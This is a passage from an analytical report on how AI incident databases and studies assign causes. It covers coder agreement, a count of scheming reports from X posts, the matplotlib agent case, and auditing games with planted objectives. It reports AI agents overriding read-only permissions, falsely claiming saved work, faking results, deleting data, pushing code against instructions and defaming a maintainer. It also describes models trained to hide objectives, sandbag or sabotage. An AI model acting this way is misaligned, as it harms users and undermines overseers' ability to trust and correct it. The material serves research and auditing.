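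Generalisation failure and distributional bias appear in both columns. A generalisation failure is normally poor performance on inputs unlike those in training, so a coder who marks it as known is making a claim about the training data. That claim may be a good guess when a self-driving car hits an oddly shaped vehicle. But a faulty sensor or a badly set braking threshold could cause the same crash, and the news story might not mention either.

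None of the ten labels in the table names the reward signal. One reason may be that many of the systems were not language models. Coders recorded autonomous driving as the known goal in 37 incidents, face recognition in 24 and chatbots in 18. They were also less certain which technology was used in systems that process language. They listed "transformer", the type of neural network behind most current chatbots, as a potential technology in 33 incidents, but it is not among the five most common known technologies.

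The AI Incident Database's first taxonomy has a similar problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, helped to develop it, and coders applied it to about 100 incidents. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, under "causative factors within AI system" coders recorded specification in 45 incidents, robustness in 35, assurance in 16 and unknown or unclear in 22. In a specification failure, the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc".

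That definition fits the deleted-test example whether the cause was the reward signal, the training data, the system prompt or the scaffolding. So a coder who enters "specification" in the field for causes is recording that the system acted against somebody's intentions, which is close to a claim about behaviour.

### How an early guess can spread

GMF's use of similar incidents can make one guess look like a pattern. Suppose a coder reads an uninformative report about a chatbot that insulted a customer and marks poor training data as a potential cause. A second coder, with an equally uninformative report about another chatbot, retrieves the first incident and chooses the same label. A third coder then finds two precedents that both rest on the first coder's guess.

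Suppose, as a simple model, that the first two incidents of some kind are labelled "reward" and "data", and that both labels are guesses. Later reports don't help distinguish the two causes, so each new coder picks an earlier incident at random and copies its label. The third incident is equally likely to get either label. If it gets "reward", the fourth has a two-thirds chance of getting "reward" too. After four incidents, the three possible reward–data splits (3–1, 2–2 and 1–3) are equally likely.

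Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After n incidents, every number of "reward" labels from 1 to n − 1 is equally likely, with probability 1/(n − 1). With 100 incidents, there is about a 40% chance that one of the labels will have 80 or more. The true causes have no influence on the split in this model, although a researcher who saw 80–20 might reasonably think it revealed something about AI systems.

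Real GMF coders have expert knowledge, so they do not copy labels at random, and some reports contain useful technical facts. Pittaras and McGregor ask for comments that explain each label, so a later reader can check whether it rests on evidence about the incident or on a similar incident. The AIID's editors say that reviewers can upgrade a label from potential to known or downgrade it. These safeguards would work best if researchers who count causes left out any label that rests only on similar incidents. Otherwise automation may make the problem worse, since Pittaras and McGregor hope that existing labels will help train software that recommends new ones.

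### The MIT causal fields

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses broader categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool gives a language model all the reports on an incident. The model summarises them and chooses a type of risk and the causal labels, then rates the severity of the harm in a second request. The tool also stores a short justification for each choice and rates whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable classification.

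The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines three causal fields and gives counts for 988 incidents.

| Field | What it records | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what is presented as the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | The stage at which the risk is presented as occurring | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

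The MIT AI Risk Repository page with the tracker's latest results covers a larger set of incidents. It shows similar proportions for timing, with 2% of incidents before deployment, and a somewhat higher share of intentional incidents, at about half.

The definition of entity includes the words "presented as", so the entry depends on what the story reports. A coder should enter "AI" when the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, and "human" when it comes from human actions "like choosing poor training data, intentional malicious design, or improper use". News stories often report improper use but seldom report a poor choice of training data. If a story reports only that a chatbot made racist remarks, the natural entry is "AI". If an engineer also tells the reporter that the company trained the bot on an unfiltered forum, the entry should be "human".

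The entry for an incident can therefore change when more information comes out. In the deleted-test example, a coder would probably choose "AI" after reading the newspaper story. If the company later admitted that its training rewarded deleting tests, "human" would be the better choice, because people had designed the reward. Most training-level causes involve such a human decision. The 699 incidents with "AI" as the entity thus include an unknown number that were caused by a developer's choice no reporter found out about.

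Timing is even less useful for finding training-level causes. The definition of a pre-deployment risk includes "vulnerabilities in the model due to coding errors", so a misspecified reward could qualify, but a coder would have to know about the reward to record it that way. Press stories usually describe harm to users or the public, which occurs after deployment. The AIID also leaves out most failures that stay inside testing, so it contains few pre-deployment events. The 2% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of failures that began in training.

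The tracker's classification by type of risk has a category closer to misalignment, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its definition mentions both reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, and goal misgeneralisation. The category is part of a system failures domain, which contains 261 of the 988 incidents. The language model put 253 of these under "lack of capability or robustness", leaving at most eight for AI pursuing its own goals and the domain's three other categories combined. That label is probably right for a face-recognition error. But when an agent ignores an instruction, a news story often can't show whether the agent misread the instruction or disregarded it.

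### Agreement between coders

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study that tested the tracker's classifications. The team selected ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports and classified them using the same instructions as the language models. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating.

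The team compared eight language models with this consensus, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was already using. The human baseline was the rate at which the two reviewers had agreed before their discussion. On the causal fields, which gave 30 ratings across the ten incidents, every model scored well above the baseline. The team found these fields the easiest to classify. But on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the models initially agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict.

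The update concludes that classification by language models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but the study measured agreement, which is evidence of reliability. Testing validity would require comparing the classifications with what actually caused each incident, and the study had no such information. Reviewers had to rely only on the reports and ignore anything else they knew about the cases, including a real cause that a company had since disclosed. This was a sensible rule for testing whether models read reports as people do.

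In the deleted-test example, two reviewers and eight models could all read the newspaper story and agree on "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment". But if the operator's prompt had told the agent to produce a clean set of tests by any means, a human instruction would have been the main cause, and all ten would have entered the wrong entity even though they described the story correctly.

The pilot is also a limited test of reliability. Ten incidents is a small sample, as the team acknowledges, and the result for the causal fields counts exact matches without correcting for agreement by chance. Chance agreement can be high when one label is much more common than the others. If two coders assigned labels at random in the proportions of the 988 incidents, they would agree on timing 94% of the time, on entity 58% and on intent 50%, or about two-thirds of all causal ratings. The pilot's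 ten incidents may have had different proportions, since the team chose them to cover every domain.

A model can also beat the human baseline, the rate at which two reviewers agree, without being more accurate than either reviewer. Suppose a field has two options, each reviewer chooses correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If their discussion then corrects every mistake, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match the consensus in 80% of cases, 12 percentage points above the baseline.

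The team plans to have people review more incidents and to hold some back for checking later versions, which should give a better measure of reliability. To test validity, the team could choose incidents whose causes became public months later, give coders only the early reports, and compare their labels with the eventual explanation. Such cases would be rare and probably unrepresentative, because companies choose which causes to publish. The comparison would at least show how often coders choose the wrong entity when they rely on early news stories.

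### What researchers have found missing

Several studies of AI incident databases have examined what information coders would need. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared the fields of three databases, the AIID, AIAAIC and Where in the World is AI? They found that the databases focused on details such as an incident's sector and location, and lacked critical information about causes, impacts and responses.

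Turri and Dzombak use terms from biology to separate what people can observe about an incident, its phenotype, from the underlying factors that produced it, its genotype. A car braking for no reason is an example of a phenotype. They argue that databases oversimplify incidents when they rely too heavily on observable categories. To find underlying causes, analysts may need the system's inputs and outputs, its training and testing data, or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Turri and Dzombak also want databases to record changes such as retraining or a modified dataset, because a system may have changed between two incidents.

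Their comparison with aviation explains why this is harder for AI. In older reporting systems, the same faulty physical part often causes problems in many machines, so one finding can apply to all of them. AI failures have so far tended to depend on the particular system and context. Aviation coders also have far more evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying the causes of accidents at several levels, from a crew's working conditions up to the organisation's processes, using extensive data from incident reports, whereas someone coding an AI incident may have only two newspaper articles and a company statement.

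*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* distinguishes unavailable information from unattainable information. A developer's reward signal is unavailable to the database's editors because somebody has it but has not published it. A system's inputs and outputs may be unattainable because its operator kept no logs, or because the data were corrupted or deliberately destroyed. The paper concludes that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. It adds that developers may not know everything relevant about an incident, since their customers can customise a model or connect it to other systems.

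Missing information about causes also affects how the editors group incidents. They call an event a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, produces similar harm and has the same causative factors. To apply this definition strictly, an editor would have to know the causes of both events. Causes are also harder to establish when an incident lasts for months, because the company may have replaced the model several times and each version may have failed for a different reason.

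The AIID has tried to fill the gaps by recording responses from developers and deployers. *From Incidents to Insights* examined these responses in a March 2025 copy of the database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met the database's own definition of an official response from a company responsible for the system. None of the five contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

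Most of the tagged responses recorded what victims, legislators and other people did after the incident, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist. Companies often blamed someone else in these replies. In Incident 123, an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adapt the model to their own practice. This suggests a deployment-level cause, but a coder who had only the quotation could not tell whether the hospital's changes had caused the errors.

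Li and colleagues faced the same limits in their study of 499 incidents involving generative AI. Two of them coded each incident for the people harmed, the type of harm and the "failure modes" that led to it, and resolved all disagreements through discussion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not infer that a failure had caused a harm, and that they could not examine a system's components from public information.

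| Stage of the failure | Occurrences | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or false claims stated as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

(An incident can have more than one failure mode.)

Reporters can discover the largest group of causes without access to a model. A story about a cloned voice in a telephone scam will usually make the malicious use clear. Problematic data collection is also visible, because it mostly concerns complaints about privacy and consent. It explains why people objected to the training data, but not why a model behaved as it did. Hallucination, the most common failure in development, describes an output. Of the 14 failure modes, poor-quality training data comes closest to a training-level cause of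 a model's behaviour, and Li and colleagues recorded it in only 25 cases.

### What the databases can still show

People who work with the databases can reasonably reply to these criticisms that much of what they want to know does not depend on the technical cause. *From Incidents to Insights* accepts that media reports contain too little detail for learning about implementation failures, but argues that they are a rich source on how companies, victims and lawmakers behave afterwards. Newspapers are often first-hand sources on this behavior, since reporters can attend public meetings or ask legislators about bills.

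In the study, incidents in which the same organisation had developed and deployed the system made up about 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a tagged response. Most of the latter involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. In Incident 597, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Reports covered the meetings parents organised, the school's efforts to educate students, the police investigation and lawmakers' promises of new legislation. Researchers could study these responses without knowing which model had produced the images.

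Li and colleagues also found that most of the incidents hurt people who had not used the AI system themselves, such as the subject of a deepfake or the victim of a scam. In an earlier study of 639 incidents, the person harmed was usually the user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, because the earlier study included many other kinds of system. This is plausible, but the earlier study also differed in using language models to classify its incidents, which might explain part of the difference.

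In the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of each year's reported incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The share that coders attribute to humans also rose. Growth in fraud probably explains much of that rise, which is not evidence that developers have become more open about their mistakes. These trends reflect what the media reported and people submitted, so they could change because journalists shifted their attention from one kind of failure to another.

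The AIID's editors argue more broadly for collecting uncertain reports. Aviation and cybersecurity also have to deal with missing facts, and both fields still report incidents. A researcher can learn from an entry with an unknown cause that an incident happened and whom to ask about it. The comparison with aviation is limited, though, because aviation reports often lead to official investigations and most AI incidents do not.

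Studying trends and responsibility is also a more modest aim than the database's original one. In August 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database blog still argued that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent repeats. Some prevention doesn't require knowing the technical cause. An operator that reads several stories about agents deleting tests can remove its own agent's permission to delete files. But a developer that wants to stop its next model from trying to delete tests has to know whether to change the reward, the data or something else.

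News stories contain more about what companies did after a failure than about why it happened. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 media articles about AI incidents and used a language model to look for explicit mitigation actions. They found some in 6,893 articles, or 71%. An existing MIT taxonomy of mitigations, drawn from published frameworks, covered about 60% of the labels assigned to these actions. For the rest, the researchers added categories such as restrictions on a system, legal enforcement, and avoidance and denial.

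Coders hope to link each kind of failure to a suitable remedy. Reported remedies can show what companies tried, but they are weak evidence about causes. If a company switches off a chatbot that insults its customers, the insults will stop whether they came from the reward signal, the training data or the system prompt.

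## Complaints and transcripts posted by users

Many complaints about AI systems never reach a newspaper. Users post them on social media, often with a transcript, either as a screenshot or a link to the whole conversation. A transcript gives a coder the exact words of the request and the reply, which a reporter would usually paraphrase. If the system is an agent, the transcript may also include the commands it ran and part of its reasoning trace.

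Details in transcripts that users post can sometimes show whether an agent made a capability error or knowingly broke a rule. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a case posted on X in which a user ran Codex in read-only mode. Codex mentioned this restriction in its visible reasoning, then gave itself wider permissions and wrote a file to disk. A news story would probably have reported only that Codex changed a file without permission, which could also happen if the agent had never processed the restriction.

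A transcript still leaves out most of what a coder would need to find the cause. Users can rarely see the operator's system prompt, and their screenshots usually identify the product but not the exact model version. In another case from X, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 assured a user that it had saved some files to disk, even after the user twice asked it to check. The files existed only in its context, the text the model can read while it works, and they were lost when the scaffolding shortened the history. The transcript shows that the agent's statement was false, but not why the agent made it. A tool might have returned a misleading success message, or training might have rewarded confident reports of finished work, and the user would have seen the same thing in either case.

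The reasoning in a user's screenshot may not be the model's own text. Anthropic, for example, has a second model summarise Claude's reasoning before users see it. Even the original reasoning can mislead, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents where it is the main evidence.

Many of the posted transcripts include a confession. One coding agent, accused of faking results to hide a bug, replied that it had done so "so you'd stop being angry". Another explained a recommendation as "control bias". These replies are new text that a model generated in answer to an accusing question. Models tend to apologise when users accuse them, so one that had made an honest mistake might well produce the same confession. A confession therefore does little to show whether the model did what it admits to or made an honest mistake.

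### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, and Mylius also built the classifier behind the MIT tracker. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. Their count is broader than this, because it includes "scheming-related" conduct that is only misaligned or only covert. They searched posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four steps:

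1. They collected posts on X that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. There were 3,391,950.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. Its instructions were to keep doubtful cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
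4. Software grouped posts that described the same event, and the team inspected every group of three or more posts. This left 698 incidents.

A post reaches the threshold score of 5 only if a scheming-related interpretation is more plausible than mundane explanations, such as a misread instruction or an ordinary factual error. At 3, the mundane explanations are at least as plausible as scheming, and at 4 they remain plausible. The prompt also told the model to assume a mundane error when in doubt.

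| Score | What the evidence must show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear signs of misalignment or covertness, but with partial evidence, minor conduct or some doubt about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong and credible evidence of conduct that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of conduct that is clearly not an error, a jailbreak or misuse | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
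| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert conduct | 0 |

About three-quarters of the incidents (516) have a score of 5, the lowest that counts. If the scorer had given every post one point less, the total would have been about 182. "Less plausible" is also a low bar. Even if the scorer was right and each of the 516 was 55% likely to be genuine, about 232 of them would be mundane errors.

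Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts, which two expert reviewers scored independently. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the gap between the two scores. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70, so their disagreement was 30% of what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus, usually the average of their two scores. As with the MIT pilot, a model can agree with the consensus more than two reviewers agree with each other without judging better than either of them.

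A kappa of 0.70 is respectable, but it measures agreement across the whole scale, while the incident count depends on the line between 4 and 5. If one reviewer gives a post 4 and the other gives it 5, kappa hardly changes, although they disagree about whether there was an incident.

A test on 52 posts also cannot reliably detect rare mistakes, which add up when a model scores 183,420 posts. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one mundane post in 500, it would let through about 365 of them, or 40% of the 895. A sample of 52 mundane posts would contain no such mistake about 90% of the time. The team read incidents by hand, but concentrated on those with high scores or particular behaviours.

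Some doubtful cases were still included. An agent in Antigravity, Google's coding environment, deleted everything on a user's D: drive after the user told it to clear the cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, which would make this a malfunction. They acknowledge that limited capability might explain several of the most harmful cases better than a covert goal would.

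Removing duplicates caused smaller errors. The software correctly merged 112 posts about Summer Yue's deleted emails into one incident. But the team split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although it described one post as a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two as later reports of events already in the group. This split adds only a few incidents to the total of 698, and the team notes that its method could also merge separate events.

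### What the counts support

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. Statistical tests show that the rise was much too large to be random variation from day to day, but they do not explain it. A simple formula shows what else could have changed:

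incidents found = uses of AI × rate of the conduct per use × share of cases that users post with evidence

If the use of agents had grown by a factor of 3.5 and users had become 1.4 times as likely to post a screenshot, the count would have risen by a factor of 3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9 even if the models behaved the same. The comparison with negative posts helps to rule out a general increase in complaints about AI, but it does not account for people switching from chatbots to agents, which can delete files and send emails. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, about a month after the data begin, and developers released several new coding models over the following months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible explanations.

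The transcripts provide good evidence for some claims about behaviour. In one incident, a coding agent running Google's Gemini pushed code to a live repository although its system instructions prohibited this without the user's permission. If the transcript is authentic and complete, the agent broke that instruction. However, screenshots can be faked, and a user can leave out the message that prompted the conduct. Shared links are harder to fake, but they may omit settings that the user chose beforehand.

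Summer Yue's case is less clear, even with the transcript. *Scheming in the wild* describes the agent as ignoring several "STOP" commands and later acknowledging that it had violated her instructions. The acknowledgement does not show that the commands reached the model before the deletions finished.

The counts cannot be used to estimate a model's tendency to break instructions, because a researcher would also need to know how often the model could have done so and did not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their method cannot supply that number. They suggest that the incidents are preliminary evidence of a tendency, because the conduct appeared in normal use. It is reasonable to conclude that some systems sometimes act this way, but the incidents do not give a rate for any particular model version.

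To explain why many coding agents released code to live systems after users had told them not to, Shaffer Shane and colleagues hypothesize that training a model for one kind of work might give it an implicit goal of doing that work. An operator's system prompt that heavily emphasized finishing the job could lead to the same transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend testing such ideas in experiments, and they compare their method with Yellow Card, the British scheme through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. A Yellow Card report can give researchers a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the medicine caused the reaction.

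### Later counts and recycled evidence

The project continues as CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the observatory's figures, gives 158 incidents for June 2026 and 306 for July. It gives 338 for the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. Sina's headline and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) both give this as the total for 2026 alone, but the text of Sina's report describes it only as the number identified so far.

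July's 306 incidents were nearly double June's count, as press reports emphasised, but slightly fewer than the 319 that the researchers had counted between 9 February and 12 March, so much of the increase was a recovery from a low June. The models might have behaved better in spring and worse in summer, but users might also have posted less for a while, or the observatory might have changed its methods. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the cases, so the count could also vary with how many of them were trying out new tools. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026) that the observatory takes account of how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems.

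The July figure then became an incident in its own right. The OECD's monitor holds an entry called OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Its evidence has passed through several hands:

1. A user posts a screenshot on X and complains about an AI system.
2. A language model gives the post a score of 5 or more.
3. CLTR publishes the number of such posts, after removing duplicates.
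4. A journalist writes about the number.
5. The OECD's language models read the article, classify it as an incident, and write a summary and a justification.

No step after the first adds evidence about what any AI system did, and some of the caution disappears. The observatory requires evidence "suggesting" scheming or related behaviour, whereas the OECD's summary describes systems that "escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions, or acted harmfully". The machine-written justification also mentions injuries to people through cyberattacks, although Sina reports that CLTR said most of the incidents had not caused major harm. The model that wrote it may have mixed in a separate story, since Eastern Eye's article also mentions a hacking campaign by hundreds of agents. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page also repeats the July count in arguing for mandatory monitoring.

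Adding the OECD's entries to the observatory's total would count the July incidents twice, once individually and once as a group. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents, but it does include famous ones such as Yue's emails. Well-known cases may therefore appear in several databases, while most others appear in only one.

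### The matplotlib case

The only incident to score 8 concerned matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected a proposed change from a GitHub account that appeared to belong to an AI agent, and the agent responded with a blog post attacking him.

Outsiders could work out some of the background immediately. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the account, crabby-rathbun, had proposed a small performance improvement for an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. He thought the code was clearly AI-generated and took the shellfish emoji on the account's profile as a sign of OpenClaw. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was open only to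 human contributors. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, researched him and accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

Shambaugh described the incident in a series of blog posts, and in the first he called it a case study of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild", according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. His posts were first-hand evidence of what the agent had published, but he could not see who was running it or what instructions it had. A person might have ordered the attack, or written it and used the agent's name as cover. Some of the press coverage was less reliable than his posts because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI system had made up, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

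The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He had run the agent through OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, switching between several AI models. He said he had not commissioned the attack or read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

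He also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file where an OpenClaw user describes the agent's character and gives it standing instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that nothing in it was explicitly designed to trigger an attack, and conclude that strategic misalignment appears to explain the case better than malicious prompting. Others blamed the file, and one critic saw toxic masculinity in the character it described.

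Those two readings do not exclude each other, and there are at least two more.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency of the model | The file did not ask for an attack | Running the same model many times with a neutral file |
| The character in the file | The file gave the agent a personality, which a model may act out without a specific order | Comparing the original file with a neutral one on the same task |
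| Direction by the operator | Only his own account rules it out | A log of his messages to the agent |
| Text from elsewhere | The agent worked online and could read other people's posts | A log of everything the agent read |

The published file makes an explicit order in the system prompt much less likely, provided the operator released the version in use that day. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent's character influenced what it did. An operator can write a combative personality without meaning to harm anyone, and the model may then treat a rejection as a fight. That would be a deployment-level cause without any malicious prompting. The prompt and the training could also both have contributed, as with OpenAI's goblins, if the file encouraged hostility and the model went further than its operator expected.

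The behavioural claim also relies on the operator's word. Shambaugh had no authority over the agent, so it did not disobey anyone it was working for when it refused to accept his decision. The attack counts as misaligned because the operator says he did not want it. That is plausible, but he had a clear reason to say so after the attack had attracted worldwide attention.

Because the operator switched between models, it is unclear which model a claim about dispositions would describe. One model might have written the proposed change, another might have researched Shambaugh, and a third might have written the attack after reading the other two models' notes. Those notes would be a deployment-level input to the third model, even though other models wrote them. A list of the models used would not resolve this, so an investigator would need a log of which model was running at each step and the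 text it received.

The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1373, with an unknown deployer, an "Unknown large language model" and six reports, including Shambaugh's post about the operator coming forward. The summary on the database's *SOUL.md* page still describes the operator and the underlying model as unidentified, which is fair, since the operator remained anonymous and no public log connects a particular model to the attack. The companies that supplied the models may once have held records of the operator's requests, but under a 30-day limit like Anthropic's, most of those records would have been gone by mid-March.

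## Experiments in which the training cause was known

Outsiders cannot check any guess about why the matplotlib agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. In an experiment, researchers can plant a cause in a model and ask other people to find it. Because the researchers know the cause, they can count how often investigators with a given kind of access identify it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

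### One hidden objective, four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 a secret objective, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model, the kind of model that stands in for human raters during training, would score highly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reused this test and describe the two stages of planting:

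1. The researchers added invented documents to the model's pretraining text. The documents discussed a scientific paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that does not exist. It listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training, on examples and on rewards, taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

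If this model had been a public chatbot, a user might have complained that it never told her to see a doctor. A journalist could have reported this accurately, and a coder might have labelled it as misinformation or poor training data. Another user might have wondered why a recipe included chocolate. Both responses would have had the same cause, but nobody would have had reason to connect them.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used searches of the training data, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, as an API customer can, and did not find the objective.

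This result is what one would expect from the argument from identifiability, but four teams is a small sample. If one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as skill or luck, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only API access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game cannot show which of them made the difference.

### Which kind of access matters

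Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent look for the same hidden objective using a chat window and tools for analysing data and looking inside the model. The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis, and it did better when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and looking inside the model were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its results may look better than they would on a new model.

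Looking inside a model can be an indirect way of searching its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that Bricken's agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder that had learned its features from text including the fake Oxford documents, and failed with one that had not. They therefore built a tool that trains a copy of the model to describe the original's internal activity in ordinary English. Agents with this tool sometimes found the root cause without seeing any training data. The tool still requires the model's weights, and its descriptions sometimes include false details.

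In the same study, agents that could search only the pretraining documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access seem to have expected misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there, but the Oxford documents were in the pretraining text. A coder who starts with a strong belief about the usual cause could make the same mistake, with much less evidence to correct it.

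Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored the agents separately on whether they found the root cause and on how many odd behaviours they found. The new tool helped agents find the cause but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. An auditor can therefore establish that a model tends to do something (the dispositional claim) without making progress on the training-origin claim.

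Most of the other experiments test only whether investigators can find the tendency. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and writing code that only appears to pass its tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. This made 56 models, one for each combination. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

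In two other games, auditors had to pick out the faulty models from a group of five. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute trained two models to perform below their real ability on some tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and prepared three honest ones. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart without further training, then 80 more with training allowed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the models.

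| Access | What investigators had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages through an API (human team) | Hidden objective | 0 of 1 team |
| Weights and training data (human teams) | Hidden objective | 3 of 3 teams |
| Chat, training data and model internals (AI agents) | Hidden objective | 13% alone, 42% with pooled findings |
| Chat only (AI agent) | One planted behaviour | 35.5% |
| Chat and large batches of generated prompts (AI agent) | One planted behaviour | 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the type of prompt |
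| Chat and a tool that reads or alters model internals (AI agent) | One planted behaviour | Below 51.6% with every tool |
| Weights, but no further training (human team) | Which of five models were sandbagging | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Weights and permission to train (human team) | Which of five models were sandbagging | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Test transcripts (AI agent alone) | Which of five models were saboteurs | 1 of 3 saboteurs flagged |
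| Test transcripts (AI agent and human) | Which of five models were saboteurs | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the rows are only comparable within a task. For planted behaviours, more access did not mean more success. The agents did best when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them, and tools for looking inside the model sometimes hurt their performance because they led them to pursue false leads. The agents were asked only what the model tended to do, not whether example conversations or documents had planted the tendency, which would have been a claim about its origin in training. The planting method did affect how often they succeeded. Averaged over all the tools, they found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the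 stronger training against confessing.

The sandbagging game is a good test of a distinction that press reports only sometimes support, between a capability error and a knowing violation. The first team trained a large model, code-named Cedar, to imitate the answers of a much smaller one unless its input contained a password. It also took the smaller model, added layers that did nothing so that it would look larger, and called it Yew. Cedar and Yew therefore made similar mistakes, but only Cedar could have done better. Before the second team could train the models, it estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and a 95% chance that Yew was.

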